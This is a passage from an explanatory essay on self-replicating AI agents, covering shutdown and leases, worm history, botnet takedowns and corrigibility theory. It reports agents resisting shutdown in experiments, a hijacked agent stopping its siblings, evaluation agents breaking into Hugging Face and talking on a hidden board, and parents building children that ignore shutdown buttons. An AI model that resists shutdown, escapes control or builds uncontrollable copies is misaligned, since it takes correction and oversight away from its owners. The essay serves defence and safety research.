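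The comparison with the other two harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, is better evidence that design matters. Both start a child only for a single job, with a prompt written for its role. A planted instruction therefore reaches a child only if the parent puts it in that prompt, and there are no long-lived siblings to order a shutdown. Memory still goes stale in both, and neither assigns tools by role, although Hermes asks the user to confirm some risky commands. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the added safety to missing features. If so, that safety could disappear when the developers add those features.

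### The proposed defences

Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the model to control tools and powers. When a child starts, the registry records what the child may use. It never changes that entry and checks every tool call against it. As in L3M, a parent can't give a child anything it doesn't have. An agent may stop only its own direct children, so the Bitcoin reporter's order would have failed. Taken literally, this limit would also prevent the main agent from stopping its grandchildren, which the model's own rule allows. An owner who relies on the main agent to shut down the whole tree would need that exception restored.

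The harness would divide the parent's memory into labelled segments, such as public, task-only and privileged, and give a child only the segments suited to its role. The popcorn rule would have stayed with the main agent. However, these labels record how secret a passage is, not how trustworthy it is. An instruction hidden on a public web page isn't secret, so every child could receive it. Blocking it would require a second label that records where the text came from. Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling to future work.

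A shared log of every correction and withdrawal would deal with stale memory. Nobody could erase an entry, and a child would check the log before acting on anything it had inherited. Cai and colleagues suggest that the harness should do this check, because a model might ignore the result. The log can't help until somebody notices that a passage is wrong, and it doesn't undo conclusions that a child has already drawn. If the reference checker has marked 40 sources as verified, withdrawing the remark about the catalogue's dates leaves all 40 marks in place.

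The paper explains how these defences would have blocked each demonstration, but it reports no trial of a working version.

### Learning that passes to the next generation

Copies can pass useful lessons to later generations in the same way they pass on errors. Anthropic measured this in a study that put models on television boxes, described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). In one experiment, instances of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model read notes that earlier instances had left. Their success rate rose from 45 percent to 84 percent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends.

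A new instance can inherit what an earlier one learned without any change to the model's weights. An instance that finds a way past an obstacle by trial and error can write it down. The next instance has the same weights, but its prompt includes what the first one wrote, so it doesn't have to repeat the trial and error.

Digital Trends compares this to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In his best-known example, giraffes stretch their necks to reach leaves and then have longer-necked young. Animals mostly don't inherit traits this way, because stretching their necks doesn't change the DNA they pass on. Von Neumann's machine doesn't pass on acquired traits either, because a dent in its body doesn't change the tape it copies. An agent, however, can add to the notes that the next agent reads, which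 are part of its equivalent of the tape, so it can pass what it discovers to all its children at once.

A rise of this size could decide whether a lineage grows. Suppose this task were the only obstacle to making a replica and each agent got two attempts before somebody removed it. The reproduction number would be 0.9 at the first success rate and about 1.7 at the last. Monitors who measured only the first generation would expect the lineage to die out.

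That example goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The instances inherited notes, but a rising score on one task doesn't show that they could have started one another. Notes about familiar equipment may also help little with a new device, and a wrong note can discourage every later agent from trying something that would have worked.

Notes also have to fit in the prompt, so a long lineage would have to shorten them from time to time. A model that keeps only what is useful for the task might cut a rule against making more copies, because the rule doesn't help an agent set up the next machine. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

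### The argument from selection

Notes can improve even in a lineage where each agent has exactly one child and no agents compete. Copies can also change through natural selection, which doesn't require any agent to learn. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), starting from conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970.

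1. Copies of an agent differ from one another.
2. Their children inherit the differences.
3. Some differences cause an agent to leave more copies than others do.
4. Those differences therefore become more common.
5. An agent that has lost a limit on reproduction can leave more copies, so the loss of limits becomes more common.

Agents without a copying limit can become the majority even if no agent has a goal of spreading. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and each generation replaces the last. Of these, 999 leave one copy each, as do their descendants, but the other has lost its limit, so it and all its descendants leave two. After ten generations, 1,024 agents have no limit, just over half of the total. If they leave only 1.1 copies each on average, they take about 73 generations to reach half, and their line may well die out early by chance. If a generation lasts 20 minutes, 73 generations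 take about a day.

Hendrycks's argument covers AI systems that people copy as well as those that copy themselves. He expects companies and armies to compete by adopting whichever systems benefit them most, and he argues that this will favour systems that are selfish and good at acquiring influence. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by the theoretical biologist alexwasburne, likewise describes tools from obsidian blades to telephones as having replicated and evolved through the people who used them.

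Selection by people doesn't have to favour dangerous traits. Farmers bred cattle to be tamer than their wild ancestors, and customers may drop agents that cause trouble. But customers can select only for what they notice. An agent that finishes sooner because it skips a safety check looks better to them until a problem arises that the check would have caught.

#### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray showed in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that software can evolve once the first three conditions hold. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves. The first program was 80 instructions long. Ray introduced random errors into the copying. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, usually the oldest first.

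Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites. Selection for speed eventually produced a 22-instruction program that could copy itself without help, nearly six times as fast as the original. Nobody had written any of these programs. The parasites succeeded by losing an ability, so selection for spreading doesn't necessarily favour greater intelligence.

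Tierra's results may not apply directly to AI agents. Ray added the copying errors on purpose and designed the programming language so that altered programs would often still run, which is seldom true of ordinary software. The memory limit and the reaper were also outside the programs, so evolution could change which programs filled the memory but not increase its size.

### Breaking the chain

An owner who could make any one of the first three premises false would stop selection from building up over generations.

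Exact copying prevents accidental differences, but it also preserves every edit, including one that deletes a limit. Weights need not vary at all. Zhou and Freeman mention that a replicator could download them again from a public site, so each child would get the published version even if its parent's weights had changed. Agents' notes still differ because agents do different jobs.

A verified template prevents children from inheriting the edits. The owner approves one set of instruction files, and the harness checks that nobody has altered it before starting each child from it. Nothing the parent has learned or lost passes to the child, so good lessons disappear too. In the notes experiment, each generation would have started over, and the success rate would presumably have stayed near 45 percent.

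The template also leaves the parent at least two ways to pass information to the child. The parent writes the message that describes the job, and can include its notes and an instruction to ignore part of the template. The two may also share a project folder. An owner can keep the message short or restrict it to a fixed form, but either restriction makes unusual work harder to delegate.

She may also want to update the template with lessons from her best agents. Inheritance then passes through her, much as in Hendrycks's account. This is safer than letting each parent edit its children, because she can examine one new version before thousands of agents start from it. But it still brings back selection. If she copies from the agents that finished fastest, she may copy a habit of skipping checks.

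A stronger barrier is to prevent sub-agents from starting others and have the harness delete their files when they finish, so that their peculiarities don't carry over to later agents. The weak point is the report each sub-agent sends to its parent, because an instruction planted there can enter the parent's memory and from there reach the next child. For the reference checker, a list of sources marked "correct" or "incorrect" would be enough, and it would leave little room for anything else.

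Whether selection removes a limit depends on where the limit is kept. If the owner's computer keeps the count and refuses the extra child, an agent that has lost the rule from its notes gains nothing. Selection would then favour only agents that found a way around the count. Keeping the number of generations small also helps. With the twofold advantage in the earlier example, agents without a limit would still make up less than 1 percent of the population after three generations.

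These barriers make the argument fairly weak for a short permitted lineage that starts from a checked template. The argument is much stronger for escaped agents, because nobody checks their templates or stops their lineage after three generations. Attempts to remove escaped agents would also select for copies that are hard to detect, because the copies that monitors miss go on to reproduce, as bacteria that survive an antibiotic do.

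### Notes that pass between siblings

Agents can also learn from agents that aren't their parents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. An agent that starts from a clean template can use a board like that to pick up lessons, errors or planted instructions from siblings that finished long ago.

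An owner therefore has to test whether siblings are really separate. An easy way, based on the popcorn experiment, is to give one agent a harmless rule that depends on a rare word, then use the word with agents that should know nothing about the rule. If any of them follows the rule, there is a leak. There may be a leak even if none of them does, because an agent can read a sibling's notes without acting on them.

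## Stopping an agent and all its descendants

An owner who finds a planted instruction in one agent can't easily tell which of its relatives have read it, so the safe response is to stop the whole lineage. A stop is complete only if it meets four conditions:

- The owner has a full list of the descendants, or a control that reaches them without one.
- She has power over the machines, accounts or keys that keep each of them running.
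- No agent starts a child while the stop is under way.
- No child carries on unseen after its parent has gone.

The owner has to block agents from starting children before she works through the list, which is easy to overlook. Suppose 20 agents each start one child a minute, and she runs a script that stops one agent every three seconds. The script stops 20 agents a minute, but the agents start 20 more, so the number running doesn't fall.

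On a single computer, the operating system can stop an agent and all its descendants at once. Linux can place a program and everything it starts in a *control group*. *docs/cgroup* (Brauner, 2021) documents a command that kills every program in such a group and in the groups inside it, including programs that are just starting or moving to another group. No agent has to cooperate, because the operating system creates every new process on the machine. But the command affects only that machine, so a copy on a rented server would keep running.

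For agents spread over several machines, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends "recursive shutdown", in which an agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. If the parent crashes before it sends the signal, its sub-agents become orphans. The framework therefore adds time limits that end orphans automatically. It also caps how many sub-agents can run and how many resources they can use, to limit the harm from any that the signal missed. L3M reduces the risk of orphans by retiring the deepest descendants first.

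The owner can also cancel the agents' credentials. In the legal register that Blycha and colleagues propose, withdrawing an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, whether or not the agents cooperate. However, the programs keep running, and one that holds a key from another source can keep working.

An agent may also have more than one parent, for example if an editor and a fact-checker share a search agent. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing authority across organisations, cancels individual links between agents instead of whole branches. If the editor loses its authority, the search agent keeps working for the fact-checker and stops only when it has lost both parents. If both links are cancelled at the same time, the system has to consider the cancellations together, because either one alone would leave the search agent running.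 *VERA*'s rule suits routine changes, but after a break-in an owner would probably want to stop the search agent even if it still had one parent, because either parent could have passed it the planted instruction.

### Orders and leases

An order to stop has no effect on an agent it doesn't reach. The alternative is to give the agent a *lease*, a right that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) designed them for computers that keep temporary copies of files from a central server. A workstation might hold a lease on a file for ten seconds, during which the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation stops answering, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. This works whether the workstation crashed or only lost its connection, and the server doesn't need to determine which.

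A lease would let an agent use its model and its machine for a few minutes at a time. The owner stops the agent and its descendants by refusing renewals. If no child's lease can end later than its parent's, every descendant stops within one term, and the owner doesn't need a list of them. That includes descendants created after she decided to stop the lineage and those she never knew about.

The owner still needs control over whatever keeps the agents running. The model provider has to reject expired keys, or the hosting company has to switch off the server, because an agent that checks its own expiry date could ignore it. Clocks also disagree slightly, so in Gray and Cheriton's design the holder treats its lease as a little shorter than the server does. The owner should likewise wait slightly longer than one term before assuming that everything has stopped.

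| Situation | Order to stop | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| The owner loses contact with an agent | It keeps running | It stops when the term ends |
| The owner doesn't know about a child | It keeps running | It stops if its key or machine needs renewal |
| The owner's control server breaks down | Agents keep working, but nobody can stop them | Healthy agents stop too |
| Time a deliberate stop takes | Seconds, if the order arrives | Up to one term |
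| Cost in normal use | Almost none | Constant renewals |

A lease fails safely by stopping an agent that loses contact, but it sometimes stops agents that were doing nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each try to renew once a minute, and one attempt in 100 fails at random. If a single failure ends a lease, there will be about 14,400 false stops a day. If the lease lasts three minutes, so that an agent stops only after three failures in a row, there will be one or two false stops a day, but a deliberate stop may take three minutes. A four-minute outage of the control server would still stop all 1,000 agents.

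Short leases needn't create much traffic. Gray and Cheriton calculated that for files used by one workstation, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further. A related scheme by Saurabh Deochake, cited in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), ties the credentials of agent swarms to a "heartbeat", a signal repeated at regular intervals.

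An owner can use both methods, sending a stop order because it is faster and relying on the lease to stop any agent the order misses. The order should carry a digital signature, because otherwise a hijacked agent could shut down its siblings, as an OpenClaw agent did in the test with the Bitcoin price.

### Worms that did useful work

People wrote programs that copied themselves across networks, and programs to stop them, long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved from machine to machine on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself as well, and another program, Reaper, searched the network for copies to log out.

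In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount this history and describe their own experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The centre had more than 100 computers on one network, many of them idle at night. A Xerox *worm* was a program spread over several of these machines, with a *segment* on each. Every segment stored the number of machines the worm should have. To add a machine, a segment checked whether it was idle. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart over the network, followed by a copy of the worm. A worm couldn't take over a busy machine, and the programs contained no code for using the local disk, so users' files were safe.

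The worms displayed a cartoon of the day, telephoned people to wake them up, shared out the work of drawing animations, and tested network connections between as many as 120 machines.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. When they restarted a machine's usual memory test, the worm soon took the machine over and crashed it again. They suspected that a damaged copy could load onto a machine but not start properly there, so the worm never reached its full size and kept searching for more machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency message to stop every segment, whatever it was doing. The message stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building had crashed.

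The worm's limit on its number of segments was weak because it depended on the segments staying in contact. When one stopped responding, the others started a replacement. If somebody disconnected the network in the middle, a worm with one segment on each side became two worms with two segments each, and all four segments were still running when the connection came back. Under a lease, lost contact causes an agent to stop instead of causing a new one to start.

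Shoch and Hupp made two changes that address this. A segment shut itself down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others, and a separate "worm watcher" could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, the worms ran flawlessly until somebody stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread across the internet without permission from the machines' owners. It contained nothing designed to destroy data, and Morris apparently wanted it to spread unnoticed. Each new copy therefore checked whether the machine already had one, and if it did, one of the two would normally quit. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the signs of an existing copy, so Morris programmed about one copy in seven to keep running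 anyway.

Letting one in seven copies keep running was far too many. A machine that the worm reached 70 times would collect about ten copies that would not quit, and busy machines slowed down until they were useless. The check limited copies per machine only if few copies arrived, and the worm spread so widely that many did. Morris also had no equivalent of the Xerox emergency message, so administrators had to disconnect machines, clean them and close the flaws one site at a time.

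### Cohen's useful viruses and Bontchev's reply

Fred Cohen, who formally defined computer viruses in 1984, argued that some could be beneficial. *Are There Good Viruses?* reports that he offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one and that nobody had yet won it. His most careful proposal was a "maintenance virus" that would spread through an organisation's network and delete temporary files. It would enter a machine only if the administrator had put an invitation file there. Each copy would also record how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism would kill offspring that did too little. Removing the invitation files would shut down every copy.

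*Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1994 conference paper by Bontchev, lists twelve objections gathered from an online forum about viruses. Six were technical, including loss of control, wasted resources and the difficulty of recalling a faulty program once it has spread. The others were ethical, legal or psychological. Bontchev accepted that Cohen's design answered several of them, but the virus checked for an invitation only by file name, and an attacker could easily edit the virus to remove the check. There was also no benefit in having the virus spread, since each machine could delete its own temporary files on a schedule.

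Bontchev thought that a self-copying program could be acceptable under strict conditions. It would spread to a machine only if the owner sent a signed invitation, and it would have to prove its identity and obey signed orders to update or stop. His best example was antivirus software that copies itself, with the user's consent, to each computer joining a company's network. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) notes that automatic antivirus updates now work in close to this way.

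Under these conditions, the program no longer controls where it spreads, so it has lost most of what made it a virus. These limits seem right for programs on other people's machines. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, objects even to worms that repair security flaws, because they change people's computers without permission. Bontchev asks whether a task needs copying at all. The case for copying is stronger with AI agents, since ten helpers can read ten files at once, but a harness can start those helpers without giving any of them the ability to start more.

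### Four ways to reach an escaped agent

None of these controls helps much with an agent that has already escaped, because it keeps running without anyone renewing its lease and may not accept orders. To stop it, somebody has to either cut off something it needs, such as a server, a model or money, or find a weakness in its software.

A hosting company can delete the server an agent runs on, but it has to notice the agent first. An agent that sends requests to a hosted model looks much like any other small web service that does the same. Some hosting companies ignore complaints, and a copy on a hijacked home device has no hosting company that could shut it down.

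Blocking the account at the model provider is probably the strongest control over an agent that consists of a few text files, but it fails if the agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. As smaller open models become better at long tasks, fewer escaped agents will depend on a provider.

Payment services can freeze an agent's card or account, which would stop a copy that pays for its computing power. Cryptocurrency makes this harder but not always impossible. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that police froze more than €41 million in crypto assets while shutting down two criminal malware networks. But freezing money has no immediate effect on a copy that uses a free service or stolen computing power.

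A flaw in the replicator's own software may let defenders disable many copies at once. In the same police operation, researchers at Proofpoint and IBM found a weakness in the control panel for StealC, a program that steals passwords, and used it to help disrupt the network. An agent might repair such a flaw, or its copies might run different harnesses that don't share it. Defenders also need legal authority to access machines they don't own.

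### Emotet

The takedown of Emotet shows how much these methods can achieve together. Emotet was ordinary malware that did not use a language model. It spread mainly through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the computers it reached. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers from the inside, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

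The authorities had an unusually good list of apparently infected computers and a way to reach them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that police found the addresses of about 1.6 million such computers. They replaced Emotet on servers in their own countries with a file of their own, which infected computers would download during a scheduled update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but left any other malware in place. The FBI also alerted more than 20 American hosting companies. On 25 April, police had the infected computers uninstall Emotet.

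Emotet returned in November 2021, when the operators of another network, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines they already controlled (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, reports that the new version had reached about 130,000 computers in 179 countries by March 2022.

Police had dealt with nearly all the copies of Emotet, but its developer was still free and could make more. He had not been identified when police began the public search described in Dark Reading's *Europol's Hunt Begins for Emotet Malware Mastermind*. An escaped agent could be harder to stop in this respect, because any surviving replica can make more copies without a developer.

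The operation was still worthwhile. Emotet was gone for almost ten months, and the new network had about 8 percent as many machines as the police had counted in the old one. Emotet's activity stopped again in April 2023, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Dangerous Sleeper*.

Emotet was easier to stop because it had central servers to take over. KadNap, a network of more than 14,000 infected devices, mostly Asus routers, hides its control points among machines that pass messages directly to one another. LeMagIT's *Botnets* (2026) reports that the network persisted after Lumen blocked traffic to the control points it had identified. Agents that make their own decisions might not need any control points.

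### Why removal has to outpace copying

Removing copies shrinks a population only if they disappear faster than new ones start, meaning the reproduction number is below 1. A single large removal delays growth but doesn't change that number. If defenders remove 99 percent of copies once and the rest keep doubling, the population recovers in fewer than seven doublings. That would take nearly eight days at the 28-hour doubling time in the television-box example, and about six hours at the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's worst case.

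Emotet recovered from one such setback within days. The number of infected computers that Black Lotus Labs was tracking dropped to 2,855 in early March 2022, then went back up to 6,435. Police acted against StealC in June 2026 and again that November, when they took down another 102 of its servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Between the two operations, StealC's operators moved part of their work to a different hosting company, as Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reports.

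Speed matters most while the population is small, because people or a script can stop only so many agents in a given time, while the number of new agents grows with the population. A script that stops 20 agents a minute would eliminate a group of 15 that each start one child a minute, but a group of 25 would keep growing. An automatic block at a model provider avoids this limit, since it can cut off a thousand copies as easily as ten.

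Defenders can also reduce the number of new copies by repairing the flaw that let copies in and changing any passwords the copies stole. At Xerox, restarting the machines did not help while the worm was still running, because it took them over again within moments. The researchers had to stop every segment of the worm before restarting the machines.

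## Whether a child agent would keep its parent's limits

People would have fewer lineages to stop if every parent agent reliably built children that kept the parent's limits. Research on whether parents would do this is mostly theoretical, and much of it predates agents based on language models. Researchers treat an agent as something that picks whichever action best achieves its goal, and study what children it would build. "Prefer" has a narrow meaning in this work. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when it could have either. An agent can have such preferences whether or not it feels anything.

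### Why a goal can be a reason to make copies

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to copy itself to other machines unless its designers took special care. The copies could play more games, and losing one machine would matter less if others kept running. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Making more agents with the same goal could be another such aim.

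The step from having a goal to making copies needs several premises.

1. The agent picks actions by how well they achieve its goal.
2. Another agent working on the goal would get more of it done.
3. The child would pursue the same goal, or one close enough.
4. The gain is larger than the cost in money, time and risk.
5. The agent has no other goal that outweighs the gain.

The second premise fails for many ordinary jobs. Suppose an agent has 40 references to check at a minute each, and briefing a helper takes two minutes. With three helpers, the job takes about 16 minutes, including six for briefings. With nine helpers, the briefings alone take 18 minutes. Once the agents have checked all 40 references, another agent adds nothing.

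Even a bounded task can give an agent a reason to keep copying itself without limit if the agent tries to maximise its chance of success. If each agent independently has a 90 percent chance of finding a certain error, two agents together have a 99 percent chance and three have 99.9 percent. Each further copy adds a little more, so an agent with no penalty for copying itself would always have a reason to do it again. If it subtracted a tenth of a percentage point for each copy, it would stop at three, because the fourth would add only 0.09 points. The goal therefore has to include a penalty for copies, or a point at which the result is good enough.

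An agent whose goal ends with its task has no reason to keep its children running afterwards, but it has no reason to stop them either. If its only goal is to finish a report, for example, it gains nothing by deleting a helper's server. At the extreme, designers could build an agent that seeks its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut itself down instead of working.

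Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the fifth premise in the parallel argument about self-preservation. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying in operation may help with one goal and hinder another. Its behavior then depends on what its goals are and how much each one matters to it, which the general argument doesn't specify. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to a mathematical version of the argument, that we can infer little about how one particular agent will behave from which actions would serve most possible sets of values. These are good objections to the prediction that every advanced agent will try to replicate, but they don't show that a given agent won't, because nobody can yet determine a model's goals and their relative importance from its files.

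Experiments on shutdown suggest that having a task to finish can be enough to make a model resist. In one, reviewed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A group at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, also reports that agents' stated reasons for carrying on include putting the task first. A version of this test with helpers already running would show whether the agent stops them too.

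### Accepting shutdown but building a child that doesn't

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. They also require that any new agents it creates be corrigible.

They examined a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, called *utility indifference*. The agent has a normal score for doing its job and a shutdown score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the shutdown button, it gets the normal score. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown score plus a correction, which depends on what it did beforehand:

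correction = (normal score expected if nobody presses) − (shutdown score expected if somebody does)

The two shutdown terms cancel on average, so the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. It therefore won't give up any of that total to change the chance of a press. After a press, it can no longer change the correction, so it does best by shutting down properly.

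The scheme fails when the agent builds something. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent starts a construction project and writes software to run the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes slightly longer and lowers the agent's normal score by one point, while machines that don't respond would lose the agent a million points in a shutdown.

| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
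|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

Because the correction offsets the million-point loss, the agent saves the one point and builds machines that ignore the button. When somebody presses it, the agent shuts down as intended, but the machines keep running. The agent doesn't prefer disobedient machines, but it won't give up any points to make them obedient. Soares and colleagues prove that the result is the same however small the saving and however large the harm in a shutdown.

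The difficulty arises because the agent must do its job exactly as well as an agent with no shutdown button, and any effort it spends on keeping its children obedient breaks that requirement. Requiring obedience above all else would also be a mistake, since the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Soares and colleagues reject the simple fix of penalizing an agent for building children without shutdown buttons, because the agent would then have a reason to look for a kind of child that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They consider a system that runs such a search dangerous even if its designers expect the search to fail.

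### The same loophole in limits on impact

Designers can also try to limit how much an agent changes the world or how much power it gains. One method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a list of side goals unrelated to the task. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could achieve that goal after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average difference. An agent that took over a thousand computers could achieve many of these goals much better, so it would receive a large penalty.

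In 2020 posts on sub-agents and impact measures, Armstrong pointed out that the parent can avoid the penalty by giving the power to a child. Suppose the side goal is to use as many computers as possible, and the parent could use five. It builds a child that takes over 1,000 more. If the child follows the parent's orders, the parent can now use 1,005 computers and is penalised for the extra 1,000. If the child ignores the parent's orders, the parent can still use only five, so there is no penalty, even though the child is using all 1,000 to pursue the parent's main goal. A penalty meant to limit the agent's power therefore gives the parent a reason to build a child it can't control.

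Designers could instead measure the power of the parent and all its children together. They would then need a definition of "child" that covers every way of making one, including persuading a person to start the program.

### A parent that insists on proof

So far the parent has had no reason to care about its children's limits. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a parent that cares a great deal. Their agents act only on mathematical proof. The agents "tile" if each can approve a successor that reasons as it does, like one tile repeated across a floor.

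The parent writes its proofs in a formal system T. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a child that follows the same rule. The child will meet situations that the parent didn't foresee, so the parent can't check the child's actions one by one and needs a general argument that they will be safe.

1. The child takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
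2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the child takes is safe.

The second step is the problem, because the parent has to prove it in T. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. Let S be "deleting every backup is safe". If T could prove the second step for this action, it would prove S, and the same would be true for any other action, however harmful. A consistent system of the usual kind therefore can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

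A formal system can prove that whatever a weaker system proves is true. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. A founder that reasons in T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₁, which can approve a great-grandchild that uses T₀. After these three generations, no extra assumptions are left, and the next agent would have to reason with less than ordinary arithmetic. The later agents may be as quick as the founder, but they accept fewer proofs.

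This would be a poor safeguard, although it looks like the shrinking allowance of births that keeps a permitted lineage finite. It restrains only parents that demand proof, so a parent that doesn't can make any number of children.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. The founder could start with a million extra assumptions instead of three, but they would still run out eventually. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a system in which the number of remaining steps is fixed but unspecified. Each generation can subtract one without reaching a known last step, but the guarantee covers only that unspecified number. A third approach replaces proof with high probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities almost exactly without contradicting itself. Small doubts can still add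 up over many generations, just as small chances of losing a limit do.

The main objection is that real agents don't reason this way. A coding agent starts a helper because the task seems to call for one, without proving anything about the helper. Agents that rewrite their own code typically use test scores to choose among altered versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a version's score on coding tests can be a poor guide to how much its own later versions will improve. They propose a measure inspired by the clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Similarly, a test of whether a child agent obeys its limits could be a poor guide to whether its own descendants will.

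Some defenders of the research reply that a long series of changes requires proof because ordinary judgement isn't reliable enough. If an agent modified itself a billion times with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, it would make about 1,000 such errors. This is a strong argument for checking long chains of changes carefully, but it barely applies to a reference checker that can't start child agents.

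### Later proposals and their guarantees for children

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes how the agent scores its actions. The agent gets a way to refuse corrections without losing points. An action's score is the reward the agent would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose reaching a target earns 10 points, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal loses one. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting a shutdown scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1.

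In the extension to descendants, the agent can also refuse corrections to any agent that comes from it, so a correctable child no longer looks like a disadvantage. Creating an agent that doesn't pass on the property brings a penalty larger than anything the parent could gain. Hudson proves that this works for every generation if the designers have a complete list of the actions that create agents that don't pass it on. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss an agent that copies its instruction files to a rented server, because copying them doesn't train a network. The objection to penalties in *Corrigibility* applies here too, since an agent could still save effort by building a disobedient child in some easy way that isn't on the list.

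The experiments tested only how an agent treats corrections to itself, such as a shutdown or a new goal. When prompts told three language models to pursue a goal changed in this way, the rate at which they disabled a monitor fell from 73 percent to 1 percent. None of the experiments gave an agent a chance to build another agent.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: defer to a human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The mathematical guarantee covers agents that start other agents, but only because the theorem defines starting a child as passing on the same five goals. A real system would have to enforce this inheritance, and Nayebi proposes to hard-wire it.

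Somebody might still alter a child after it is created. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually finishes. A perfect checker of agents could therefore tell, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Checking becomes manageable if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. A child with a fixed lifetime is therefore easier to check than one that may run forever, provided it leaves nothing running when it ends.

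#### Thornley's neutral agents

Thornley starts from a problem with agents that can rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose such an agent prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to a long run in which it earns $1. A short run can't be exactly as good as both, so the agent must have a preference between the short run and at least one of the long runs. With many possible outcomes, the agent will often have a reason to delay its shutdown or bring it forward.

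Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts to get the best expected result while ignoring how likely each length is. It therefore won't give up anything to postpone its own shutdown.

The proposal alone doesn't close the loophole about child agents. Suppose an agent's owner might shut it down at noon or at five, and the agent has three options.

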